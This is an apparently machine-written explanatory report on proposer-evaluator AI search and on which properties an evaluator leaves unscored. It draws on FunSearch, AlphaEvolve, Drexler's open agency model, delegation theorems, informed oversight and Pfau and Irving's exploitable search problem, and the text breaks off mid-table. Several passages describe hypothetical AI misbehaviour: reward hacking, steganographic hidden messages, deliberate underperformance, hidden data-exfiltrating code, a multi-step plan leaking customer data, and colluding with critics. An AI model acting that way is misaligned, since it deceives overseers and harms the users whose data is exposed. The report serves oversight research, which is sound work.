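# What an evaluator leaves unconstrained when an AI proposes the candidates

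## How a search with a proposer and an evaluator works

Many AI systems solve problems by having one part, the proposer, generate possible answers and another, the evaluator, grade them. The proposer is usually a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text and code to write either. Each possible answer is called a candidate, and can be something such as a computer program, a mathematical proof, a plan or a batch of training data. The evaluator is an explicit procedure that scores every candidate and determines which ones the system keeps. The two parts run in a loop, so the proposer can use earlier successes in later attempts.

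Searching with a proposer and an evaluator is older than language models. Genetic programming, which John Koza set out in a 1992 book, blindly alters and recombines pieces of code and keeps whatever scores well. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes the newer systems as the same evolutionary algorithm with a language model in place of the blind alterations. According to *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), such a system has a task with an executable evaluator, a stored population of candidate programs, one or more models that write changes to them, and a search procedure that selects which stored programs to use for the next generation.

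### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, is a simple example of the loop. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applies it to several problems, including bin packing. In this problem, items of various sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go straight into a bin of fixed capacity. The aim is to use few bins. A person writes an "evaluate" function that runs a packing rule on sample inputs and measures the result. The person also writes a skeleton program in which the search can change only the function that ranks the bins for each incoming item. The search started from "best fit", the common rule of choosing the fullest bin that still has room for the item.

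In each turn of the loop, a database draws two stored versions of the function and places them in a prompt, the lower-scoring one first, followed by the empty heading of a third version. The language model fills in the third, and an evaluator runs the new program on the sample inputs. The system discards incorrect programs and stores the rest in the database with their scores, and these may appear in later prompts. The language model doesn't change during the search, so all the progress accumulates in the database. On the benchmark set with the most items, the evolved rule used 2.47% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 4.94% for best fit.

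The way FunSearch picks programs for the next prompt matters for everything that follows. It computes a signature for each program, which is the list of its scores on every input, and groups programs with the same signature into a cluster. It then draws cluster i with probability

Pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

where sᵢ is the cluster's overall score (the mean, for example) and T is a "temperature" that sets how strongly the draw favours high scores. Inside a cluster every program has exactly the same scores, so the formula has nothing left to work with. FunSearch therefore adds a separate rule that favours shorter programs. It has another rule for restarts: every four hours it clears the weakest half of its separate subpopulations and reseeds each with the best program from a stronger one, and if two programs tie for best, the older one wins. Neither length nor age enters the score,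 yet both affect which program the model sees next, because the designers wrote rules for them.

AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, uses the same loop on larger programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues report in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that it rewrites whole files of up to hundreds of lines, while FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines, and that it needs thousands of model samples instead of millions. The user supplies a function that maps each solution to one or more numbers, which the search maximises. They used it to find a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications instead of 49. Google DeepMind reports in its public announcement, also titled *AlphaEvolve* (2025), that a scheduling rule from the system recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

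In a diagram by Novikov and colleagues, the human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve figures out "How?". The commercial version divides the work the same way. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* assigns the models, the database and the prompts to Google's service and the evaluator to the customer. But the human's definition of "What?" is rarely complete. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that some desirable traits, such as simplicity, are difficult to capture in the scoring function, and they let users add separate model calls to grade them.

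### The loop in late 2026

In both of those systems the evaluator runs the candidate. The evaluator in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026) checks proofs instead, because the candidates are programs for quantum computers that nobody has built yet and that ordinary computers cannot simulate. Researchers write a specification in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. The specification fixes what the quantum program must do and how to count the resources it uses. It leaves blanks for the program, its claimed resource count and proofs that both are correct. Teams of agents running on Gemini 4, a Google model, fill in the blanks.

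The agents can edit any file in their own workspace, so a separate verifier replays each submission in a clean environment and compares it with a frozen copy of the specification. The submission fails if the agents have altered a target theorem or a definition it depends on. By default, a passing solution must also cut resource use by at least 5% to enter a shared wiki, from which new teams can start. The researchers review only the specification. The system produced a circuit for a fusion simulation that needs 11.8 times fewer resources than the best earlier design, and an arcsine routine that needs 290 times fewer.

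Proposers have also taken over more of the search. In AgenticEvolve, a persistent agent runs each subpopulation, chooses which stored program to build on, and tests its ideas in its own experiments before it submits anything. Peng and colleagues count 316 submissions to the formal evaluator across twelve problems that asked for the equation behind a data set. LLM-SR, an older-style system that scores everything the model writes, made 12,000 and recovered fewer of the equations. The gain in efficiency is large, but much of the selection now happens before the evaluator scores anything.

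### Two sorting programs with the same score

Suppose an evaluator grades programs that sort lists of whole numbers. It runs each candidate on 1,000 test lists, rejects any that produces a wrong output, and ranks the rest by speed. Programs A and B both pass every test and take the same time.

| Property | Program A | Program B | Does it affect the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output on the 1,000 test lists | Correct | Correct | Yes |
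| Running time | 2 milliseconds | 2 milliseconds | Yes |
| Memory | Makes a second copy of the list | Sorts the list in place | No |
| Readability | 12 lines with plain names | 60 lines of index arithmetic | No |
| A list with a missing entry, which no test contains | Stops with an error | Drops the entry and carries on | No |

Running time and output on the test lists are scored properties. Memory use, readability and how a program handles a missing entry are unscored properties, meaning that two candidates can differ in them and still get the same scores. The accepted set is every program the evaluator would pass, including many that nobody will ever write.

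Every program has to use memory somehow. Since both ways score equally well here, the choice is a free parameter, and the proposer makes it. If the proposer only writes programs like B, the system will only select programs like B, because the evaluator can only keep candidates it receives. The selection rule also affects which parameters are free. Under a threshold rule, which accepts any candidate whose score reaches a fixed level (here, any correct program that finishes within 5 milliseconds), even speed is a free parameter among programs within the limit.

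A proposer might favour B because of a tendency, which is a regular bias in what it offers that need not serve any aim. Romera-Paredes and colleagues note that language models learn from code written by people and so tend to write similar code. Prompts can create tendencies too. OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, by default suggests simplifying a program once it passes 500 characters. Peng and colleagues switched this off in their comparison because code length was not part of the score and the suggestion would steer the search towards shorter code. A goal, by contrast, is an outcome that the proposer chooses its candidates to bring about. A proposer with a goal might offer B because B drops missing entries.

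The quantum programs have the same kind of free parameters. Shirobokov and colleagues score a circuit by multiplying its number of qubits (the units of quantum memory) by its number of T gates, an operation that takes many resources on error-corrected machines. A lower score is better. Their arcsine circuit uses 100 qubits and 3,698 T gates, for a score of 369,800. A correct circuit with 200 qubits and 1,849 T gates would get the same score. The researchers expect early machines to be shorter of qubits than of gates, which would make the 100-qubit circuit more useful to someone who wanted to run one soon.

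### A wrong score and an incomplete one

Unscored properties are easy to confuse with evaluator exploitation, or reward hacking, in which a candidate gets a high score without doing the task the score was supposed to measure. For example, a program that recognises the 1,000 test lists and returns stored answers would score well for sorting speed without sorting anything, so its score would be wrong about the property it was meant to measure.

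Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, the company's guidance for AlphaEvolve users, warns that the search may find inputs that make the evaluator return artificially high scores, through quirks of computer arithmetic or leaked test data. The search may also raise one part of a weighted score and neglect the others, or break a constraint because the penalty is too small. One recommended check is the run time, since a program that finishes in microseconds has probably hard-coded the answer. Formal proof does not rule out the problem either. Some of the quantum candidates gained from the way the specification counted Toffoli gates, a type of compound operation, without improving the circuit itself, and the specification had to be changed.

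A score can mislead in a similar way even when the code contains no trick. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs evolved against the public tests of a programming contest and rescored them on the private tests that decide the real ranking. On one problem, the programs from OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points over the run, while those from another system, ShinkaEvolve, lost 1,610 even though their public score had gone up.

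A and B both sort the test lists correctly in 2 milliseconds, so neither exploits the evaluator. Better instruments would still show a tie, because the score is accurate but contains no information about memory. Better measurement of the intended quantity can therefore distinguish the two failures, since it exposes evaluator exploitation but not an unscored property. Most of Google's advice is about better measurement, such as validating the winners on fresh data, fixing the random seeds, and keeping the scoring code where the model cannot see it. To address an unscored property, somebody has to notice that it matters and then decide to score it.

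B's handling of the list with a missing entry could be either an unscored property or a fault that the tests missed, depending on what the evaluator's owner wanted the score to measure. If the owner only meant to sort complete lists of whole numbers, the score is accurate and the dropped entries are an unscored property. If the owner wanted a program that handles any list safely, B has a fault that the tests missed, and its score is too good. This is a good reason to write down what the score should measure before the search begins. A proof leaves less room for missed faults, since the quantum specifications cover every permitted input and not just a sample, but it doesn't check properties that the specification leaves out.

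A proposer with a goal could exploit what an accurate score does not constrain. It could write a hidden function, which is behaviour that the evaluator's tests do not trigger. For example, a sorting program could send the list to an outside server whenever an entry is missing. Code can also pass its tests and be insecure without anyone having planned it. The proposer could leave a hidden message through steganography, encoding information in its choice among equally acceptable candidates, such as the order of lines that would work in any order. Or it could strategically underperform by deliberately withholding a faster sorting program that it is able to write.

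Views differ on how far an evaluator that anyone can read determines what the system selects. One view is that the evaluator determines the outcome, because no candidate survives without a good score, whatever the proposer is like. Another is that the proposer determines everything the score leaves open, because it supplies the candidates. A third is that nobody decides these unscored properties. They shift during a search without anyone intending it, partly because each program that returns in a prompt can pass on its unscored traits along with those that earned it a good score.

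## The view that the evaluator decides what gets selected

The case for this view starts with the fact that an evaluator is easier to inspect than a language model. Nobody can read the billions of numbers in a model and predict which programs it will write. An evaluator is usually a modest amount of code or a formal specification, so anyone who has it can work out what it rewards, and therefore what a search will select.

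The rule also treats every candidate alike. The evaluator for the sorting programs runs each one on the same 1,000 lists and rejects any program that gets a list wrong, whether its author was a careless model, a hostile model or a person. The proposer's arguments and past record don't affect the result.

The owner can also change the rule. Suppose the owner of the sorting search discovers that Program B drops missing entries. They add lists with missing entries, state the correct output, and rerun the stored programs. B now fails, along with every other program that mishandles those lists, and the owner doesn't need to know why the model wrote them that way. Shirobokov and colleagues made this kind of repair when they corrected how their specification counted gates.

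Another argument for this view comes from replacing one part of the system at a time. FunSearch used the same loop on several problems. With an evaluator for bin packing it evolves packing rules, and with an evaluator for another problem it evolves something else. If someone kept the bin-packing evaluator but replaced the model with another of similar skill, the search would presumably still end with a good packing rule, though perhaps one that looks different.

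### Drexler's separation of roles

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) bases an approach to AI safety on keeping these roles apart. Drexler proposes a collection of AI services, each with a limited task, whereas much of the earlier writing on advanced AI imagined a single agent that makes plans and carries them out. In the report's sketch of an engineering system, one component talks to the client and another turns the conversation into a technical specification. The core of the system then generates designs, simulates them and scores them against the objectives and constraints. A design must pass screening and a comparison with competing designs before anyone uses it.

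A later essay, Drexler's *The Open Agency Model*, applies the idea to language models. In Drexler's proposal, generative models produce a variety of plans, a variety of critics help choose between them, and other agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with budgets and schedules. The system discards most of what the models generate. These are roles rather than levels of ability, so an extremely capable model could fill any of them. Plans have to be in a form that the agents carrying them out can follow, which also lets the critics examine them, and a badly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection.

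Drexler also argues that strong selection leaves little room for anything the score doesn't reward. A racing car, for example, can't carry forty passengers because its design gives up what racing doesn't need. The same happens with software if the score penalizes computing time and memory, because any part of a program that doesn't help with the task then makes the score worse.

The report takes this furthest in a thought experiment where many untrusted AI systems compete to write the smallest possible "learning kernel", a program that can learn a range of test tasks, such as translation, chemical synthesis and theorem proving, once it has training data. The score depends heavily on the kernel's size in bits. Facts about geography or history take up bits, and the training data can supply whatever facts a task needs, so competition should strip them out, along with any harmful plan that relies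 on them. The evaluator only has to count bits for this to happen, and doesn't have to recognise a harmful plan.

This argument is strong because it describes a score that controls properties nobody thought to list. But it holds only to the extent that competition between candidates is effective. A million-bit kernel that is 1% longer than necessary has about 10,000 spare bits, and the score doesn't determine their contents. The argument also requires the score to penalise the right properties. In the sorting example, neither memory nor length affects the score, so selecting harder for speed would favour A's or B's use of memory only if one of them happened to be faster.

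The choice of score can also remove a reason to manipulate people, as Drexler shows with the case of an AI adviser. Say one plan would be worth 10 to a client but is hard to sell, so the client has a 50% chance of following it. Another is worth 8 and comes with a flattering pitch that raises the chance to 90%. If the evaluator scores advice by its expected results, the plans get 5 and 7.2, and the flattering one wins. If it scores advice by what would happen if the client followed it, the plans get 10 and 8, and the first one wins because persuasiveness no longer affects the score.

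Under the second score, the best plan gets the same score whether its explanation is honest or manipulative, so the wording is left unconstrained. Drexler also expects competition to favour advisers that people like over advisers that are right, so an owner may well pick the worse score.

The arrangement fails if the critics collude with the proposer. Drexler argues that such collusion is fragile. It is easiest among a few similar systems that interact repeatedly and can observe each other, and much harder among many systems with different histories, opposed objectives and one-off decisions, especially when one honest critic is enough to expose the deception. A restatement of the argument, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, adds that designers can limit which components communicate with each other.

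A proposer can't collude with a test suite or a proof checker, because neither has interests. This is an advantage of explicit evaluators over AI critics. However, an explicit evaluator checks only what somebody wrote down, while a good critic might notice a problem that nobody listed.

### What a threshold guarantees

Drexler's argument is informal, but economists and computer scientists have a formal model of a similar arrangement, called delegation. A principal needs a solution but can't search for one, so an agent searches and brings back a proposal. For example, a regulator rules on a merger that the merging companies designed. The principal can only accept or reject the proposal, and can't pay the agent more for a better one.

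Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, calculate how much a principal loses by delegating a search to an agent. In their main model, the agent draws n candidates at random from a distribution. Each candidate has a nonnegative value x to the principal and a nonnegative value y to the agent. The principal announces beforehand which candidates she will accept. The agent sees all n candidates and shows her one, whose x she can measure. Her result is compared with what she would get by seeing all n candidates herself and choosing the one with the highest x.

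In this report's terms, the principal's rule is the evaluator, the agent is the proposer, x is the score and y is whatever else the proposer favours. AgenticEvolve is close to this set-up because its agents test ideas in their own experiments and submit only some of them.

Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that there is always a threshold rule that gives the principal, on average, at least half of the benchmark. Under this rule, she accepts any candidate whose x exceeds some level θ (or, for some distributions, equals or exceeds it). The result holds even if the agent prefers exactly the candidates she values least. To set θ, she needs to know n and the distribution of x, but nothing about y.

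The proof is short. Take the case where x varies continuously, and set θ so that there is a 50% chance that at least one of the n candidates passes. Write (xᵢ − θ)⁺ for the amount by which candidate i exceeds the threshold, or zero if it doesn't, and E for an average over all possible draws. The best candidate can't be worth more than θ plus all of these excesses added together, so

benchmark ≤ θ + Σᵢ E[(xᵢ − θ)⁺]

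Half the time something passes and the principal gets at least θ, which contributes ½θ to her average. She also gets the excess of the candidate that the agent offers. The agent may choose the passing candidate with the smallest excess, but when only one candidate passes there is nothing to choose. For any candidate i, the chance that none of the others passes is at least ½, because half the time nothing passes at all. Therefore

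principal's average ≥ ½θ + ½ Σᵢ E[(xᵢ − θ)⁺]

which is half of the limit on the benchmark. The agent's values don't appear anywhere in the calculation.

This result comes from an older topic in probability called prophet inequalities. A gambler sees n random prizes one at a time and must take or refuse each before seeing the next, while a prophet knows all of them in advance and takes the largest. Samuel-Cahn proved in 1984 that a gambler who takes the first prize above a suitable threshold wins, on average, at least half as much as the prophet. Kleinberg and Kleinberg noticed that delegation is the same problem. If the agent's candidates are lined up by y, highest first, an agent who wants a high y will offer the first one that passes, which is also the one the gambler would take. The gambler's guarantee holds for any order of prizes, so the principal has the same guarantee whatever the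 agent prefers.

In general, no rule can guarantee the principal more than half of what she would average by searching alone. Suppose that almost all candidates are worth 1 to her, and that one batch in 100 also contains a candidate worth 100, which the agent likes less than all the others. If she searched alone, she would average 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99. If she accepts everything, the agent always offers an ordinary candidate and she gets 1. If she accepts only the rare candidates, she gets 100 once in 100 batches, which also averages 1. Kleinberg and Kleinberg show that for extreme enough versions of this case, no rule gets her noticeably more than half.

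That example depends on the agent preferring what the principal values less. If x and y are independent and vary continuously, the agent's choice among the candidates that pass is random with respect to x, and the guarantee rises from 1/2 to 1 − 1/e of the benchmark, or about 63%. The proof sets the threshold so that at least one candidate passes with probability 1 − 1/e.

If she can also observe y, she can demand a higher x from the candidates that the agent likes best. The guarantee is then (1 − 6/n) × 0.745, which is above 63% once there are at least 40 draws. A more elaborate exchange with the agent, such as asking for reports or ranked lists, would achieve nothing that she can't achieve by accepting or rejecting a single proposal.

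The guarantee of one half also holds in a second model, in which both sides know the options and the agent must bear a cost to find out whether each one is feasible. The principal sets her threshold on x − c/p, where x is the option's value, c is the cost of investigating it, and p is the chance that it works. An option worth 10 that costs 2 to investigate and has a 50% chance of working counts as 6. The rule secures at least half of what she could get from the best possible search of her own, after search costs.

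All of this requires the principal to measure x correctly. *Simple Delegated Choice* (Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2024) studies a principal who can forbid options in advance but can't check the value of the one the agent picks. In one example, each of n options is worth almost 1 with probability 1/n and otherwise nothing, and the agent's bias always makes it take the last option on the permitted list. With ten options, the chance that at least one is good is 65%, but the principal's chance of getting a good one is only 10%. With 100 options, those chances are 63% and 1%. An owner whose evaluator has a flaw that the proposer can exploit is in a similar position, because a high score is then no evidence of a high value.

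The benchmark is also weak because it compares the principal with someone who sees the same n draws, and the model takes the distribution of those draws as given. If a language model never writes a certain kind of program, that kind is missing from both the benchmark and the result. If the proposer is poor, half the value of its best candidate may be small.

### What the threshold leaves to the agent

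A simple case shows what the guarantee covers. Let x and y be independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and let the agent offer the passing candidate with the highest y. At least one of n candidates passes with probability 1 − θⁿ, and the x of a passing candidate averages (1 + θ)/2. The principal therefore gets

(1 − θⁿ) × (1 + θ)/2

on average, counting a batch in which nothing passes as zero. With 10 draws and a threshold of 0.72, this is 0.963 × 0.86, or about 0.83. If she searched alone she would get n/(n + 1), which is 0.91.

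If k candidates pass, the highest y among them averages k/(k + 1). Averaging this over the batches in which at least one candidate passes gives 0.71. If the principal had searched alone and chosen by x, the y of her choice would have averaged 0.5, because x carries no information about y.

| Draws | Threshold for x | Average number that pass | Principal's average x | Average x if she searched alone | Average y of accepted candidates |
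|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.72 | 2.8 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.948 | 5.2 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 0.999 | 10 | 0.9995 | 0.9999 | 0.90 |

These thresholds are close to the best ones for this distribution. The threshold in the proof has to work for every distribution with independent values, and is stricter. With 10 draws it would be 0.905. The principal would then reject every candidate 37% of the time and average only 0.60, while the y of accepted candidates would fall to 0.57. A stricter threshold reduces the agent's influence, but in this case it also lowers the principal's own value by more than a quarter.

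As the number of draws increases, the principal and the agent both get closer to their own ideals. The longer search produces more candidates above even the higher threshold, so the agent has more to choose from. The theorem's guarantee about x holds in every row of the table, but it doesn't cover y.

Whether this matters depends on what y is. If y is the length of variable names and the agent prefers short ones, no harm is done. If y is the amount of private data that a program leaks, the search with 10,000 draws produces programs that score better and leak more. When a proposer uses the freedom an evaluator leaves it to pursue a goal of its own, AI safety researchers call this the exploitable search problem.

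A principal who could see all the draws would do better. She would take the one with the highest x, and y would average 0.5 again. FunSearch is closer to this case, because its evaluator scores every program the model writes. But programs in FunSearch can tie, which candidates in the example never do because x varies continuously.

### An oracle that outputs one bit

One way to deal with the properties of accepted candidates that the evaluator doesn't check is to let none of them out. The Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle is a thought experiment that does this. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory is a standard list of axioms from which mathematicians can derive almost all of mathematics. People choose a theorem, state it formally, and give it to a powerful AI that they don't trust, running in a sealed system. The AI writes a proof. A checker tests whether every step follows from the axioms and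 outputs a single bit, 1 for a valid proof and 0 for anything else. The operators then destroy the proof.

The accepted set here contains every valid proof of the theorem, and these can differ greatly in length, method and style. People outside see only a 1 whichever valid proof the AI supplies, so it can't hide a message in the order of its lemmas or put a dangerous idea into an argument that people will study. If the checker works and the axioms are sound, the AI also can't get a 1 for a false theorem. Its only remaining choice is whether to supply a proof, so a 0 means only that no valid proof arrived. The operators can release the answer at a fixed time so that the delay doesn't carry information.

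Critics reply that this system is safe but nearly useless, because somebody has to know in advance exactly which theorem to ask about. In many fields, including the theory of AI safety, finding the right statement is most of the work. The answer also leaves out what people usually want. An engineer who asked whether a device with certain properties is possible and got a 1 would still have to design it. If the search for quantum programs had run inside such an oracle, the researchers would have learned that a more efficient circuit exists without seeing the circuit itself.

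The AI would be far more useful if it could suggest theorems or show its designs, but either would give it back some of the choices that the oracle removed. This is the difficulty with restricting output as a general remedy.

### The Riemann hypothesis proof

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, has served as an example of a question for the oracle. In November 2026 an AI helped settle it, and the people involved kept the proof. Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The communities around Lean and Mathlib, its library of mathematics, report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and that they certified it as correct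 the next day after several independent checks.

This is a strong example for the view that the evaluator decides what gets selected. No one is going to read 17 million lines, and no one had to trust Claude or Alpöge. Someone who trusts the checker needs to understand only the formal statement of the theorem and the definitions behind it. If the proof had contained a mistake, the checker would have rejected it, regardless of how famous the problem was or how capable the model was.

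But because Alpöge released the proof, the properties that the evaluator didn't score also became public. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports computer checks that confirmed the proof, along with a second version posted on November 25. The second version has 76,000 lines and is more than 220 times shorter than the first. His checks also confirmed that the result extends to a wider family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

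Both versions are correct, so the oracle would give each a 1. But the shorter one is much easier to work with, since a team of mathematicians could hope to study its 76,000 lines. That improvement came from the person or system that wrote the shorter version, and the checker played no part in it.

The critics of the oracle undervalue the single bit in a case like this. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a trustworthy 1 would have removed that assumption from all of them. But the thermite would have destroyed any new method in the proof. Mathematicians need the proof itself to learn such a method, and the checker accepts both the version with 17 million lines and the one with 76,000.

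## The view that the proposer decides whatever the score leaves open

Lean's checker would accept either version of the Riemann proof, so whoever wrote the proof chose which one mathematicians received. On the view that the proposer decides, this is typical. The evaluator rules out some candidates, and the proposer picks from the rest, which can include an enormous number of very different candidates. Some may even differ in ways the owner cares about and would score if she could.

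### The informed oversight problem

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a difficulty of this kind in 2016 and named it the informed oversight problem. An agent produces an output, and an overseer rewards the agent according to how good she thinks the output is. The overseer may misjudge the output even if she is smarter than the agent, because its quality may depend on thoughts that the agent had while producing it and she never had. *Informed oversight*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment, illustrates the problem with a few puzzles.

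In one puzzle, the agent fills in part of a Sudoku grid, and the overseer wants to reward it only if the rest can be completed. Suppose the grid has many solutions and is so large that a computer can't easily settle the matter, as it could for a newspaper Sudoku. The overseer can find solutions herself, but almost none of them will match the squares the agent filled in, so they don't help her judge its work. If the agent started from a complete solution, it can show her that solution, and she can check every row, column and box to confirm that the partial grid can be completed.

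Other puzzles use a one-way function, which is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to run backwards. SHA-256, for example, turns any input into a string of 256 bits. Suppose the overseer wants a string that is the SHA-256 output of some input beginning with 111. She can't recognise such a string by looking at it, but if the agent reveals the input, she can confirm it by running the function once.

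Now suppose she wants a string that the function does not produce from any short input beginning with 111. An honest agent would give her 256 random bits. A dishonest agent could choose a random x, put 111 in front of it and give her the function's output, which looks just as random. Revealing x would prove that the dishonest agent had cheated, but an honest agent has no comparable proof that its string is good. It would have to show that no suitable x exists, and the only known way to do that is to try every x. If x has 100 bits, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possibilities, and a computer that tried a billion billion of them each second would need about 40,000 years. Yet almost every string is good, because at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings come from a forbidden input. The chance that random bits would match one of those strings is below 1 in 2¹⁵⁰.

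The same difficulty can arise when an overseer wants cat pictures with no hidden messages but can't tell which pictures contain one. She has to score pictures with and without messages the same, so the hidden content is a free parameter, even though she knows pictures can hide messages and would like to control that content. In the sorting example, an owner who noticed that memory mattered could start scoring it, but this overseer can't score hidden messages because she can't detect them.

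Arbital considers letting the overseer examine the agent's reasoning along with its output, but she would have to understand how the agent thinks. She could also require the agent to prove that it chose its string at random. This would solve the string puzzle but does not seem to carry over to very different problems. A commenter on the entry points out that realistic cases have arguments on both sides, so the problem becomes how to bring out the negative ones. A paid fault-finder could help in many such cases, but in the string puzzle only the agent knows x.

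Testing ordinary software involves a similar asymmetry. A single input that makes a sorting program misbehave proves that the program has a fault, but a thousand successful tests don't prove that it has none. A formal proof can, but it requires a formal specification, and most requests to an AI come without one.

### The exploitable search problem

Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems and studies their safety, define the general problem in *Unexploitable search* (2025). They consider an AI that answers many queries, for each of which there are many good answers. Write x for a query, y for an answer and R(x, y) for a known reward, such as a score for correct code. The agent's average reward over the queries it is likely to receive is

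R̄ = E[R(x, y)]

An efficient agent usually can't find the very best answer to every query, so the definition allows a margin. The agent counts as doing its job if R̄ is within some small amount ε of the best average that is realistically achievable. Within that margin, a misaligned agent could pursue either of two aims:

1. It has a secret reward S(x, y) and gives the answers that make S as high as possible.
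2. It uses its choice of answers as a hidden channel, so that someone who reads y can recover extra bits z that have nothing to do with the query.

The exploitable search problem is to train the agent in a way that prevents this and barely reduces R. Pfau and Irving are mostly concerned with the secret reward, but nobody knows what S is, and the definition of the channel doesn't mention it. They expect blocking the channel to roughly block the secret reward too, because an agent can only serve S by letting S influence its answers. They propose a game between two models that pushes the agent to choose at random among good answers.

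The margin lets the agent choose how to distribute its losses. If R runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, the agent can give up 10 points in total over 1,000 queries. It could lose a hundredth of a point on every answer, or answer ten queries as badly as possible and the rest perfectly. An owner who watches only the average can't tell the two apart. Pfau and Irving restrict the problem to low-stakes tasks, where no single failure is a catastrophe. The concern also arises in high-stakes settings, but they think a guarantee against all vulnerabilities there would probably reduce it too.

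Even on low-stakes tasks, harm can build up across answers. Suppose a company asks an AI for a function that records errors, and the AI writes one that saves the customer's full input along with the error message. Weeks later, the company asks where to keep the records, and the AI suggests a folder that many programs use. The company then asks for a backup script, and the AI writes one that copies the folder to a server shared with contractors. Each answer is a normal way of doing what the company asked and would pass a normal test, but together they give the contractors access to customers' data.

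Three such choices might produce this result by accident. If the AI chose at random between two equally good options each time, the chance would be 1 in 8. For a scheme that needed 20 such choices, it would be about 1 in a million. An agent that aims at the result can get it every time, with the same scores as an agent that chose at random. A reviewer who sees one answer at a time would have nothing to object to. In a discussion below the post, a defender of the approach mentions this case, in which reviewers can identify any single catastrophic step but can't recognise preparations spread over many steps, perhaps because nobody has access to the whole history or time to read it.

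Pfau and Irving give the example of an AI that advises researchers on which experiments to run first. Each recommendation is sound, but the AI consistently fails to mention things the researchers have overlooked. A commenter objects that this is underperformance, since a good evaluator would prefer an answer that mentioned the oversight. The commenter considers other cases more typical, such as code with an added security hole or an experiment subtly arranged to give the wrong result. If people could recognise such flaws once someone pointed them out, the owner could train a second AI to do that. This would not catch flaws that nobody can recognise even with a good explanation, or schemes like the one with the backups, where no single answer contains a flaw.

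The definition describes what an evaluator permits. It does not establish that any proposer has a secret reward. Without one, the 20 choices would be unlikely to be consistent with one another.

### Ten bits out of 10,000

A proposer without any goal can still decide a great deal, because it writes nearly all of every candidate. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking one item from a list of N takes log₂ N bits, so an evaluator that picks the best of 1,000 candidates supplies at most about 10 bits. Even a short program of 1,250 characters has about 10,000 bits. Apart from the evaluator's 10 bits, the program's contents come from the proposer and the owner's prompt.

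We can also state the limit as a probability. If a proposer gives each program some feature with probability p, the chance that at least one of N candidates has it is at most N × p, so the chance that the winner has it is also at most N × p. Choosing from 1,000 candidates can therefore raise a feature's probability from one in a million to at most one in a thousand, however much the score rewards it.

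Bits are a poor measure of importance, so this argument for the power of the proposer isn't decisive. If a program has 20 variables and the proposer picks each name from 64 reasonable ones, the names account for 120 bits that hardly anyone will care about, while a single bit can determine whether the program sorts in ascending or descending order. The provability oracle outputs only one bit, but for the Riemann hypothesis that bit would matter a great deal. Ten bits of selection might settle everything the owner wants, but one unscored bit could also determine whether a program sends private data to a stranger.

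Search loops also select many times. A thousand rounds of picking the best of 1,000 could supply up to 10,000 bits, as many as the whole program contains. A real search would get less, since later rounds partly select for features that earlier rounds have already established. Still, FunSearch drew millions of samples, so the 10-bit limit for a single choice greatly understates how much information its evaluator could supply.

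Extra rounds can't select for a property that has no connection with the score. If memory use neither affects the score nor correlates with anything that does, selection supplies no bits about it in any round, and the proposer's tendencies or chance will determine it. This is a better argument for the view than the total of 10 bits, and it doesn't depend on how long the program is or how many candidates the evaluator compares.

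### What share of promising proposals are good

A public argument in 2022 concerned a harder case, where the property people care about is also the one they're trying to judge. Jan Leike, an AI alignment researcher, had suggested in *A minimal viable product for alignment* that people could build an AI that is good enough at alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend) and let it find better methods, rather than solve the whole problem of making advanced AI safe themselves. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, defines the milestone as an AI that is at least as good as top human experts. Under either standard, someone has to judge the AI's proposals.

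John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that selecting proposals that look promising to a reviewer also selects for proposals that fool the reviewer. Christiano replied that how serious this is depends on the field. He said that in mathematics, physics and computer science, people can often recognise good work that they could not have produced, even without a formal statement of the problem. He put alignment somewhere in the middle. Wentworth, citing an earlier essay of his, answered that evaluation is easy in those fields because they have robust definitions of what they study, which alignment doesn't have yet. Christiano thought that robust definitions, too, are easier to recognise than to invent.

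Another participant tried to estimate how many promising proposals would work. Of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible strings of 10,000 bits, perhaps 2¹⁰⁰⁰ are coherent English, 2²⁰⁰ are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and 2¹⁰⁰ are proposals that would work. In that case, only one promising proposal in 2¹⁰⁰ is correct. Selecting harder for proposals that look promising wouldn't help, because the remaining 100 bits of selection have to favour proposals that are correct.

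Someone asked whether those 2²⁰⁰ proposals would survive a week of study by a top researcher, and the reply gave different numbers for different lengths of review. If the number of correct proposals stays at 2¹⁰⁰, those numbers imply the following shares.

| Review | Proposals that look promising | Share that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check during training | 2³⁰⁰ | 1 in 2²⁰⁰ |
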